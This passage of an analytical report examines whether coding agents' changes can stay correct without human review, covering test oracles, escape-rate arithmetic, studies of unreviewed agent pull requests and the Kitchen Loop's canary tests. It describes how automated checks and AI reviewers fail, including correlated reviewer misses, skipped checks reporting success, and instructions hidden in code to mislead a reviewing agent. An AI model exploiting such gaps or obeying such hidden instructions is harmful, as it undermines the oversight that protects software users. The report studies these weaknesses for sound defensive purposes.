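# Can autonomous code changes keep software correct without continuous human review?

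## Regressions, oracles and the arithmetic of many changes

A regression is a change to a program that breaks something that worked before. Programmers have long guarded against regressions with automated tests, run after each change, and with code review, in which a second programmer reads the change before it joins the shared code. Code review is hard to keep up when the changes come from coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until they stop. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes two software products that agents developed in a continuous loop, each with roughly 150 merged changes a week. Reviewing every change to just one of these products would mean reading thirty each working day, and that product would accumulate 500 changes in less than a month.

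If nobody reads every change, automated checks alone have to protect the software's quality invariants, which are properties that every change must leave intact, such as correct results, security or speed. How well they do this depends on how often they detect a violation and how many changes pass through them.

### From an edit to a release

Suppose a web shop asks an agent to add discount codes to its checkout page. The agent works on a branch, a copy of the code separate from the one customers use. It edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures, edits again, and stops when the tests pass. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for checking and merging.

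The pull request must now pass the merge gate, the set of conditions a change must meet before it enters the shared code. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, a project's owners choose those conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the usual ones: a certain number of approving reviews, and a list of status checks (builds, test runs, security scans) that must all succeed. Owners can also require the branch to contain the latest shared code before it merges. Without that rule, two changes can each pass the tests alone but break the program together. Once a pull request meets every condition, GitHub can merge it automatically.

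A person normally reviews and approves a change before it is merged. When GitHub's own agent, Copilot, writes a pull request, the approval of whoever requested the work does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub (2026) extended its AI reviewer in August to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI review can count as a required approval. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A project that turns it on, requires one approval and merges automatically can accept a change that no person has read.

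After a change is merged, many companies release it in stages. They send it to a few machines or users first, and to more only if monitoring shows no problems. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic causes errors on 1% of all requests instead of 20%. (Google calls the small first group the "canary". In this report, a canary is a known-bad input fed to a check on purpose to see whether the check catches it.) Staging limits the harm from a bad change, but it only reveals faults that show up in the monitoring. In Google's example, the best signals are error codes and response times. A checkout page that promptly returns the wrong discount with a success code would not affect either signal.

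### The oracle problem

A test that runs the new discount code needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the number the code returns is right. The oracle can be an assertion, a reference program, a specification or a proof.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. The function is partial, so it gives no verdict for some behaviours. The paper judges oracles against a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, which nobody can have except for trivial programs. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle lets faults through, an incomplete one raises false alarms, and in general no oracle is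 both sound and complete.

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable oracle. Some programs are written to compute answers that nobody knows. A forecaster who could check tomorrow's temperature in advance, for example, would not need to run a weather model. For other programs, people disagree about what the right behaviour is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that engineers and users may have different oracles, and therefore addresses the narrower question of whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the code.

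Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is a human, who may know informal expectations and conventions that aren't written down. A project that drops human review loses this knowledge unless someone has first turned it into checks.

Regression testing partly solves this problem by using the previous version of the program as the oracle. Roy defines a regression oracle as a repeatable check of whether the system is at least as good as before. But the previous version may already be wrong. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) explains that tests that record current behaviour detect later drift but cannot reveal faults already present when the recording was made. If someone re-records the expected results after a regression, the faulty behaviour becomes the expected result, and a later repair will show up as a regression.

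Barr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intended change in behaviour. A bug fix leaves the old oracle valid, a new feature adds to it, and a changed requirement overrides part of it. In the last case, someone must rewrite the old expectations. If the agent does so in the same pull request, it changes both the code and the standard used to check it.

### Four kinds of oracle

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the function isLeapYear as its running example. The function should return true for years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 1900 is not.

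A fixed assertion states the expected result for a particular input, for example that isLeapYear(1900) must return false. It is exact and takes little effort, but it covers only one year, so a function that is wrong only for 2100 would pass. Its value also depends on where the expected result came from, which the assertion does not show. Mughal and Bilal point out that two assertions with the same syntax can have different sources, such as a written rule and a language model's guess. If a model takes the expected result from the existing code, it copies any bug in that code into the test. In just over half of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle had no specification to check against.

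A reference program is a second program that does the same job. The tester feeds both the same inputs and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. For leap years, one could compare the new function with an established calendar library for every year from 1 to 10,000, without knowing the answers in advance. The method's strength depends on how independent the two programs are. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference highest and a consensus among several versions written by the same model lowest, since those versions may well share a misunderstanding.

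Stated properties are conditions that must hold whatever the individual answers are. Barr and colleagues give the exponential function as an example. Since e^a × e^(−a) = 1, a program p that computes it must satisfy p(0.3) × p(−0.3) = 1, up to rounding, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. A program that mistakenly computes powers of 2 also satisfies the condition, as does one that returns 1 for every input. Testers usually need several properties because a single one rules out many wrong programs but not all.

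A proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check step by step, that the program meets a written specification for every permitted input. For isLeapYear, it would show that the function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. This covers every year, including 2100. The proof does not show that the specification is right. If someone specified only "divisible by 4", there could be a valid proof for a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

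A much weaker check, available to nearly every project without extra work, is whether the program crashes or hangs. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it misses any fault that produces a plausible wrong answer.

### Five hundred changes

Sensitivity, written s, is the probability that an oracle flags a regression that is really there. An escape is a regression that passes every check and enters the shared code. Let r be the fraction of changes that introduce a regression. A change becomes an escape only if it contains a regression and the oracle misses it, so the escape rate per change is

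p = r(1 − s).

The chance that one change produces no escape is 1 − p. If changes are independent, the chance that n changes in a row produce none is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The expected number of escapes is simply n × p. Take n = 500 and r = 2%, a figure chosen for illustration:

| Sensitivity s | Escape rate p | Expected escapes in 500 changes | Chance of at least one |
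|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 2 | 87% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

If 2% of changes introduce a regression (r = 0.02) and the oracle catches 19 regressions out of 20 (s = 0.95), the chance that a single change breaks something unnoticed is one in a thousand. Over 500 changes, the chance of at least one unnoticed regression is 39%. To reduce that to 5%, the oracle could miss only about one regression in 200. Halving r lowers the risk per change as much as halving the oracle's miss rate, 1 − s, because the risk is the product of the two.

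The formula treats each change as one attempt, but an agent whose change fails the tests will try again. If retries are independent and have the same r and s, the share of merged changes that are escapes is r(1 − s)/(1 − rs). At r = 2% the difference is negligible. If the agent gets half its attempts wrong and s = 90%, the share rises from 5% to about 9%.

Two assumptions matter more. The first is that regressions occur independently. They can cluster, for instance when an agent misreads how a module works and then builds several features on that misreading. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of escapes, but it does change the chance of having any. If the five expected escapes in the table's first row arrive in groups of five, there is on average one group, and the chance of at least one escape drops from 99% to about 63%.

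*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in successive stages, compared the agents' own final test results with hidden tests of the new feature. The agents' passing results were wrong 28.7% of the time after a successful stage and 75.5% of the time after a failed one. These percentages don't estimate r or s, because the hidden tests measure whether new features work, not whether old ones broke. But they do make it hard to believe that the outcome of each change is independent of earlier ones.

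The other assumption is that s stays constant. If the code grows and the checks do not grow with it, s falls. If s falls evenly from 95% to 50% over the 500 changes, the expected number of escapes becomes 2.75 and the chance of at least one becomes 94%. A large codebase may also contain more faults that are hard for checks to catch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on known security flaws. The reviewers found 69.6% of the flaws whose cause lay in one file and 38.5% of those that spanned five or more. Larger changes are harder to review, but the drop also appeared among changes of similar size.

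An obvious remedy is to stack checks. Two independent checks with s = 90% would together catch 99% of regressions, but if both miss the same ones, the pair catches only 90%. The AI reviewers' misses did overlap. If they had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by every agent would have been less than one, but a group of flaws got past them all. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) found that better models for verifying code repairs do not necessarily make independent errors.

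### Why passing results do not reveal sensitivity

A team can see how many changes its oracle flags. That number is n × r × s on average, but the team knows neither r nor s. Suppose the oracle correctly flags 5 of 500 changes. The team would see the same result if 1% of the changes were bad and the oracle caught them all, if 2% were bad and it caught half, or if 10% were bad and it caught a tenth. The number of regressions left in the product would be 0, 5 or 45, respectively.

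A perfect record can mean that regressions are very rare or that the check cannot detect them, and more passes will not show which. If 2% of changes cause regressions (r = 2%) and the check catches 95% of them (s = 95%), the chance of 500 changes passing without a single flag is about 1 in 15,000. If the check catches none (s = 0), all 500 are certain to pass. Roy reports over 1,094 merged pull requests with zero regressions "detected by the regression oracle", and that qualification is essential because the oracle may have missed some.

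A silent failure is a state in which the checks report success while an invariant is broken or untested. Some silent failures come from the way the merge gate works. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the project requires that job. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that a job that depends on a failed job is itself skipped, and may not block the merge either. If the tests wait for a build, the build fails, and the gate requires only the tests, the change can be merged untested. Any person or program with write permission, including an agent, can also set the state of a status check directly, unless the owners specify the source they will accept.

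Other silent failures occur in the tests themselves. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for "rotten green tests", which pass although some of their assertions never run, and reports 427 of them. In a test from Alibaba's Sentinel project, an assertion depends on a list that is always empty, so it never runs and cannot fail the test.

Researchers can estimate s by introducing a known number of regressions. Mutation testing does this by planting small faults in the code and counting how many the tests detect. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues use it to find faults that an oracle misses, and generate extra test cases to find its false alarms. The same method works for a whole chain of checks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a benchmark of 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free control changes. The pipeline's reviewing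 agent rejected 46 of the defects and named the planted defect as its reason in 44 of those cases. The reasons matter because a reviewer that objected to everything would also reject the defects. When the researchers switched off one automatic check at a time, the reviewing agent caught every defect that the missing check would have stopped.

Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known oracle, and less often by whether it catches injected faults. The catch rate for injected faults measures only how well tests detect faults of that kind. A test suite that detects every swapped plus and minus sign may still miss an agent's misunderstanding of what a discount code is for.

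## What human review catches, and what happens without it

Automated checks do not have to be perfect to replace a human reviewer. They only have to catch what the reviewer would have caught. Since a reviewer usually reads a change that has already passed the tests, what matters is the probability, h, that the reviewer notices a regression the automated checks missed. With a reviewer in place, the escape rate is

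p = r(1 − s)(1 − h),

so dropping the reviewer multiplies escapes by 1/(1 − h). If reviewers catch a fifth of the regressions that the checks miss, escapes rise by a quarter without them. If they catch half, escapes double. If they approve whatever passes the tests, h is zero and dropping them lets no extra regressions through.

### The case against mandatory review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review has become redundant for most changes. He relies on existing evidence and reports no new experiment.

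Monperrus takes four goals of code review from a study of Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013): finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He thinks agents can serve all four. A human reviewer typically reads the diff, or the changed lines. An agent can also read the rest of the file, the tests, the documentation and the history of each function, then write a fix and test it. Automatic tools already handle much of the style enforcement, and an agent can write an explanation of each change when it merges. He concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

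Many organisations now let agents write code and have people review it. Monperrus considers this a dead end. Agent-written code tends to look plausible and consistent, so its errors are hard to see in a diff. Reviewers approve it because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too long. Their approval gives false assurance, and the review queue grows as agents write faster.

Monperrus also argues that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time and delay. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for feedback. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review takes as long as before. However, he does not estimate how many defects only a human would have caught, and his argument depends on that number.

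His main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real reported problems in Python projects and succeed if their fixes pass the project's tests. This measures how well agents write code that passes tests, whereas a reviewer's job before code is merged is to find faults that tests miss. He also cites research in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained human reviewers. That evidence is more relevant, though a reviewer can write good comments and still miss the one serious fault.

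Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last category is hard to apply, because an agent that doesn't know a requirement can't tell that a change depends on it. Suppose everyone at the web shop knows that discount codes must never apply to gift cards, but nobody has written it down. An agent reviewing the discount change would see correct arithmetic and passing tests, and would have no reason to call for a human.

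Monperrus considers the objection that AI reviewers may miss defects and approve changes without any sign of doubt. He proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure. He also considers the objection that a model may overlook the same kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and recommends leaving security approval to the latest models specialised in security. Both remedies need reviewers whose mistakes differ, but the eight AI reviewers tested on known security flaws overlapped in what they missed, so adding reviewers probably helps less than Monperrus hopes.

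An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem, and that human reviewers do not have it. He argues that reviewers of individual changes rarely settle whether a change fits the long-term design or respects users' privacy, and he would leave those questions to design documents, requirements work and monitoring after release.

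### How good are human reviewers?

Monperrus's doubts about human reviewers rest on two studies of code review at Microsoft. By his account, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and questions of intent, although finding defects was a main reason for reviewing. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) concluded that reviews do not catch deep errors in logic and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

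These findings cast doubt on review as a reliable filter, but they do not provide a value for h. With r = 2% and s = 95%, only about one change in a thousand reaches the reviewer with a regression, so even a perfect reviewer would comment almost entirely on other things. To measure h, researchers would have to plant faults that pass the tests and count how many the reviewers find. Monperrus also cites the 2015 paper for his claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, but the paper is too old to be evidence for that.

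The better argument for human reviewers is that they know things that neither the checks nor the agents do, such as the rule about gift cards. They also need to maintain that knowledge, because someone has to understand the software to decide what the checks should test. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code they own. They recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that no person reads any more.

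Some open-source maintainers already apply a stricter standard to agents than to people, and seldom merge agents' pull requests without third-party approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones in the same five repositories. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Pull requests that a third party had approved merged about 95% of the time, whoever wrote them. Without such approval, 12% of agent pull requests merged, compared with 61% of human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work.

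A refusal does not always mean that a reviewer caught a defect. In crewAI, one of the projects, the same deletion merged when a person submitted it but stalled when a bot account did. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 68.4% of pull requests merged when only people had commented on them, compared with 45.2% when only AI reviewers had. The higher rate may reflect improvements made after human feedback, but it may also arise because people don't comment on changes they do not want.

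### A company that wrote more than it could review

He and colleagues studied how code review changed at a mid-sized software company where AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, compared with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months.

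The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving more of them without comment.

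This is roughly what Monperrus predicted, though reviewers can also read code carefully and approve it without comment. Some evidence also suggests that people do check AI-written code before approving it. Monperrus and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

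Waiting times eventually fell because a growing share of pull requests were merged without a human comment. Among those that did receive one, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. Across all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

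### How many agent changes merge unreviewed?

Estimates of the share of agent pull requests in public repositories that get no human review range from about a tenth to more than four fifths. They differ mainly because researchers studied different repositories and counted different things as review.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample covers only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten GitHub stars (user bookmarks). Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) applied the same rules to 268 pull requests from July and August and found 54.5%. The mix of agents differed between the two samples, so the rise need not mean that any team reviewed less. Including smaller repositories makes a large difference for some agents. For Devin, the share of merged pull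 requests with a human reviewer drops from 32% to 13.3%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher figure in AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests that many researchers use. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, in repositories with at least 100 stars, 84% had no human review. About 61% had no review at all, and another 23% had only AI reviews. But in repositories for which the dataset also contains human-written pull requests, 70% of agent pull requests and 69% of human ones had no human review, so the kind of project seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code.

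*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

The share of changes that appear unreviewed depends on both the sample and the definition. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) used the same definition, no outside comment or review before merging, for two datasets and found 79.3% in a version of AIDev and 49.0% in MOSAIC-3M. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, 79.1% of which showed no feedback loop and no edits by a reviewer. That definition would include changes that a person read and silently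 approved.

| Source | Sample of agent pull requests | What counts as review | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 1,059 in five repositories | Review or comment from any other account | 11% |
| Amplifying, May–June 2026 | 230 merged, smallest projects excluded | A human reviewer other than the author | 44.3% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* | MOSAIC-3M | Any outside comment or review | 49.0% |
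| Amplifying, July–August 2026 | 268 merged, smallest projects excluded | A human reviewer other than the author | 54.5% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 364 merged | Visible feedback or a reviewer's edits | 79.1% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* | AIDev, version 5 | Any outside comment or review | 79.3% |
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in AIDev, merged or not | Any human review | 84% |

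A human may still have read many of the changes in the lower rows. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study in which Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who handled them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's work, corrected it and merged it. A rule that requires a reviewer other than the author counts this as a review if the agent opened the pull request under its own account, but not if the developer opened it under theirs. This may partly explain why Amplifying's first sample shows a human reviewer for 78.3% of Copilot's merged pull requests and only 33.3% of Claude Code's.

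Catching regressions depends mainly on whether someone who knew what the software should do read the change closely. The number of reviews doesn't show whether anyone did.

### What a low revert rate can hide

If unreviewed changes were breaking things, we might expect developers to undo them more often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 from five agents and 4,027 from people. It followed the merged ones for 90 days and looked for reverts, which undo an earlier commit.

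The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ significantly from the human rate. On this measure, agents as a group look no worse than human programmers, and the choice of agent matters more than whether one was used.

These percentages are not reliable failure rates. Users choose which agent gets which task, and Codex may have received easier ones. The repositories also differ. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. Codex's revert rate alone was calculated from 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,006 of those (45%) came from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison.

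The counting method also affects the results. For each pull request, Kraishan checked later commits to the file it had changed most and flagged those with revert-like messages. He notes that this misses "silent rewrites", in which someone replaces faulty code without calling it a revert. From his description, the method might also count reverts of other changes to the same file.

Codex had the lowest revert rate and also the least review. Kraishan had review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Codex's changes may have been simple and safe enough to need little review. Alternatively, projects that did little checking before merging may also have done little afterwards, leaving faults in place.

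For a fault to show up as a revert, someone has to notice it within the 90 days, trace it to the change that caused it, and undo that change in a way the researcher recognises. Leaving aside reverts made for other reasons, the measured rate is roughly

revert rate = f × d × u,

where f is the share of merged changes that contain a fault, d is the chance that someone notices the fault and traces it, and u is the chance that they respond with a recognisable revert. A rate of 6% could mean that 8% of changes are faulty and three quarters of those end in a revert, or that 30% are faulty and a fifth do. When a failure is silent, d is close to zero. Such failures add almost nothing to the revert rate, however many there are.

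At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 but reverts by only 1.4. Bug fixes had grown by a factor of 2.6. Some of those fixes may have repaired older code, and AI tools title their pull requests more uniformly, which makes fixes easier to count. But a developer with an agent may also find it quicker to repair a fault than to undo the whole change, in which case reverts would become rarer even if faults did not.

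He and colleagues looked for signs of such repairs. After an AI-authored change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the researchers attribute most of the increase in bug fixes to busier authors. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

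A real loss of protection could be hard to see in these rates. Suppose reviews with comments catch half of the regressions that the automated checks miss, and silent approvals catch none. If the share of changes reviewed with comments falls from 39% to 21%, as it did at this company, and nothing else changes, the number of regressions that escape per change rises by only about 11%. But with 3.1 times as many changes, total escapes are about 3.4 times as high. The AI reviews that the company added may have prevented some or all of this increase, but a steady revert rate would not show how much.

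Other measures of what happens after a merge have similar weaknesses. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes earlier research in which agent-written code was about as likely to be removed as human code but needed more corrective maintenance, which a count of reverts would miss. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and found that whether Devin's code appears to last longer than human code depends on how researchers measure survival. Survival is also an odd test of correctness, since people mostly change code whose faults they have noticed. If the web shop's discount code wrongly applies to gift cards and nobody finds out, those lines could stay for years and count as durable.

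## The Kitchen Loop: 1,094 merges and no detected regression

Roy makes the most direct claim that software can stay correct without anyone reading the changes. He says his 1,094 merges without a detected regression suggest that, given good enough checks, "autonomous code changes can maintain (and improve) quality invariants without continuous human oversight".

His agents developed the two products in early 2026. Both come from Almanak, a company that makes tools for decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run as programs on blockchains. One is a framework for writing automated trading strategies. The other is Edge, which Almanak describes as a real-time feed of DeFi opportunities. Edge has more than 46 detectors that scan market data and publish signals, such as an unusually high yield or a suspected hack.

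| | Trading framework | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Iterations of the loop | 122 | 163 |
| Merged pull requests | 728 | 366 |
| Merges per iteration | about 6 | about 2 |
| Automated tests at the end | 10,913 | 2,171 |
| Regressions the oracle detected | 0 | 0 |

### Six phases

Most coding agents start from a task that someone has given them. In the Kitchen Loop, an agent acts as a customer, tries something the product claims to support, and records what breaks. Roy calls the full list of claims the specification surface. For the trading framework, it covers 14 blockchains, more than 30 protocols (services such as exchanges and lenders) and 21 kinds of action, such as swapping one token for another. Each iteration has six phases:

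1. Backlog: an agent ranks the tickets, or descriptions of work to be done, and adds new scenarios when they run low. People can add tickets to the same list, and the agents treat them no differently.
2. Ideate: an agent picks a scenario, writes a small program as a customer would, and runs it. About 30% of scenarios use a single feature, 50% combine several, and 20% attempt something the product can't do yet.
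3. Triage: an agent turns each failure into a ticket with a suspected cause and the relevant files.
4. Execute: for each of the most urgent tickets, an agent writes a fix and tests on a separate branch and opens a pull request.
5. Polish: other AI models review the pull requests, agents repair the problems, and the loop merges whatever passes.
6. Regress: an agent runs the regression oracle on the merged code and records the results, but fixes nothing.

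The oracle therefore runs after the merge, so it can only find regressions already in the shared code, although Roy credits it in the safety record with catching problems before the merge. The merge gate consists of the ordinary tests, the AI reviews and a simulated user test.

Repeating the cycle gives agents a chance to catch their own mistakes. In iteration 130 on Edge, an agent found that one detector could hang while connecting to a data source. Another agent added a five-second time limit, but put it after the step that was hanging. In the next iteration, an agent tried the detector again, found the fix incomplete and reopened the ticket. A second pull request then put the whole connection under the time limit, and no one had to step in at any point. The process would help less with a fault that produces a plausible wrong answer, because the agent playing the customer would have no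 reason to report it.

### Checking the balance, not the message

The trading framework's main tests have four layers. An example strategy from Almanak shows how they work. If the cryptocurrency ETH costs less than $2,000 and the account holds more than 1,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, the strategy swaps 1,000 USDC for ETH. Otherwise it does nothing.

The first layer checks that the framework can turn this instruction into valid blockchain transactions. The second runs the transactions on a local copy of the blockchain, so no real money is involved. The third checks that the framework can read the amounts from the resulting receipt. All three can pass even if the trade was wrong, for example if it swapped 100 USDC instead of 1,000. So the fourth layer reads the account balances before and after the trade and compares the difference with the expected amounts. If a trade is supposed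 to fail, the balances must stay the same.

Roy calls these tests "unbeatable" because they compare the result with something the author of the code cannot fake. This is an improvement on tests that only check for a success message. The observed balance is independent of the agent, but agents write many of these tests, including the expected balance, so an agent that misunderstands a fee could put the same mistake in both the code and the test.

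Roy also counts a test as a valid pass when market conditions don't trigger a trade. Suppose a regression made the framework read every ETH price as $20,000. The example strategy would never buy, and unless another test checked the price, its passes would look the same as those of a strategy waiting for a lower price.

Running the code against real market data exposed serious faults. In iteration 89, an agent found that the framework assumed one type of token always sold at full value, when the market price was about 19% lower. The blockchain would have rejected nearly every sale because the price fell outside the limits that traders normally set. A unit test, which checks a small piece of code in isolation, could easily have used the same wrong price and passed.

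Edge needs a different oracle because its signals depend on market conditions that soon change. The oracle's first layer checks the format of each signal, the second compares the signal's claims with outside data, and the third looks for duplicates and old news. In the fourth, three AI models judge whether the signal's conclusion follows from the data.

### Thirty-eight passing tests and a broken feature

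Roy's best example of the weakness of ordinary tests is a backtesting service, which tries out a trading strategy on past data. An agent wrote the service and 38 unit tests covering how it received requests, tracked jobs, stored data and limited its workload. All the tests passed, the code met the style rules, and the agent opened a pull request.

Nobody had started the service and sent it a request, and the tests covered everything except the calculation that customers wanted. The agent had never connected the backtesting engine to its price data or trading-fee models, so the service accepted every job and then immediately failed it.

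To catch such cases, Roy added a user test to the merge gate. The agent that built the feature writes a test card with exact commands and the exact output a user should see. At least one step must check that the feature rejects bad input. A fresh agent then follows the card in a clean copy of the project. It cannot see the code changes, the ticket or the first agent's conversation, and it must not edit any product files. For the backtesting service, the card would have to include starting the service, submitting a job and getting results, so the test would fail when the job failed.

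The fresh agent uses the weakest model available, because a weak model is more likely to get stuck where a real user would, while a stronger one might work out what an unclear instruction meant. When the fresh agent finishes, the first agent checks whether any product files changed. If any did, the test fails and a person has to investigate.

However, the gate does not use the weak model's main advantage, which is that it fails on unclear cards. If the model can't follow a card because it is ambiguous or won't run, the loop logs the problem "for process improvement" and does not block the change. As a result, the gate stops a broken feature if its card is clear but lets it through if the card is unusable.

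The first agent also decides what the card covers. If the agent building the web shop's discount codes did not know the rule about gift cards, it would write a card that covered only ordinary products, and the fresh agent would confirm that the discount worked. Separating the two agents keeps the second from excusing faults in the code, but it doesn't add requirements the first agent didn't know.

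Roy does not report how often the user test rejected a change or how often the test was wrong. He lists the test's benefit over the author's own tests, and the value of using a weak model, as hypotheses for others to test. The backtesting example shows why such a test is needed but doesn't show how well this one works.

The AI reviews are also hard to assess. Roy analysed 23 longer discussions in which models from different companies debated designs, strategies or code. All 23 ended in agreement, and none concluded that a proposal should not be built. Roy considers universal agreement implausible and has since required the models to argue against each proposal before it can go ahead. Most of these discussions were not reviews of individual pull requests, but they are a reason not to assume that agreement among models is independent confirmation.

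### Canaries

Roy tested Edge's checks with canaries, which consisted of 21 false or misleading signals and three simulated failures of outside data sources. The signals fell into four groups. The first were easy to spot, such as one claiming a yield of 999,999%. The second contained accurate information that was out of date or no longer worth reporting, such as an event that had already ended. The third drew wrong conclusions from real data, and the fourth mixed true and false claims.

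The checks caught every obvious canary in all 163 iterations. But they caught only 33% of the outdated ones at first, and this rate did not improve for more than 70 iterations. Over the same period, real signals passed the checks at high rates, which would have looked reassuring without the canaries. In iterations 50–60, 90–97% passed the factual check and 92–100% passed the check for old news.

Roy first tried to fix the problem with the three-model panel, but it caught between zero and two of the outdated canaries in each iteration, and its results didn't stabilize. He then added fixed rules, including lists of stale stories and past events, and the checks caught every outdated canary for about 40 iterations. (Roy's accounts of this fix differ. He dates it to iteration 124 in one place and before iteration 88 in another, and in an appendix he credits additional fact-checking code.) He concludes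 that fixed rules work better than a model's judgement for safety-critical checks.

For canaries already in the test set, the rules clearly worked better. But a rule written to catch a known canary will keep catching it, so 40 successful iterations are little evidence that the rules would catch outdated signals nobody has thought of. Even if the five outdated canaries had been new to the checks, catching all five would be weak evidence, because checks with a true catch rate of 55% would do so about 5% of the time. A better test would use new canaries in each iteration, written by someone who had not seen the rules.

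The canaries also test only whether Edge's checks flag a bad signal once it exists, not whether they flag a detector that has stopped producing signals. Roy reports no similar test for the trading framework, which accounts for two thirds of the merges.

### Pause gates

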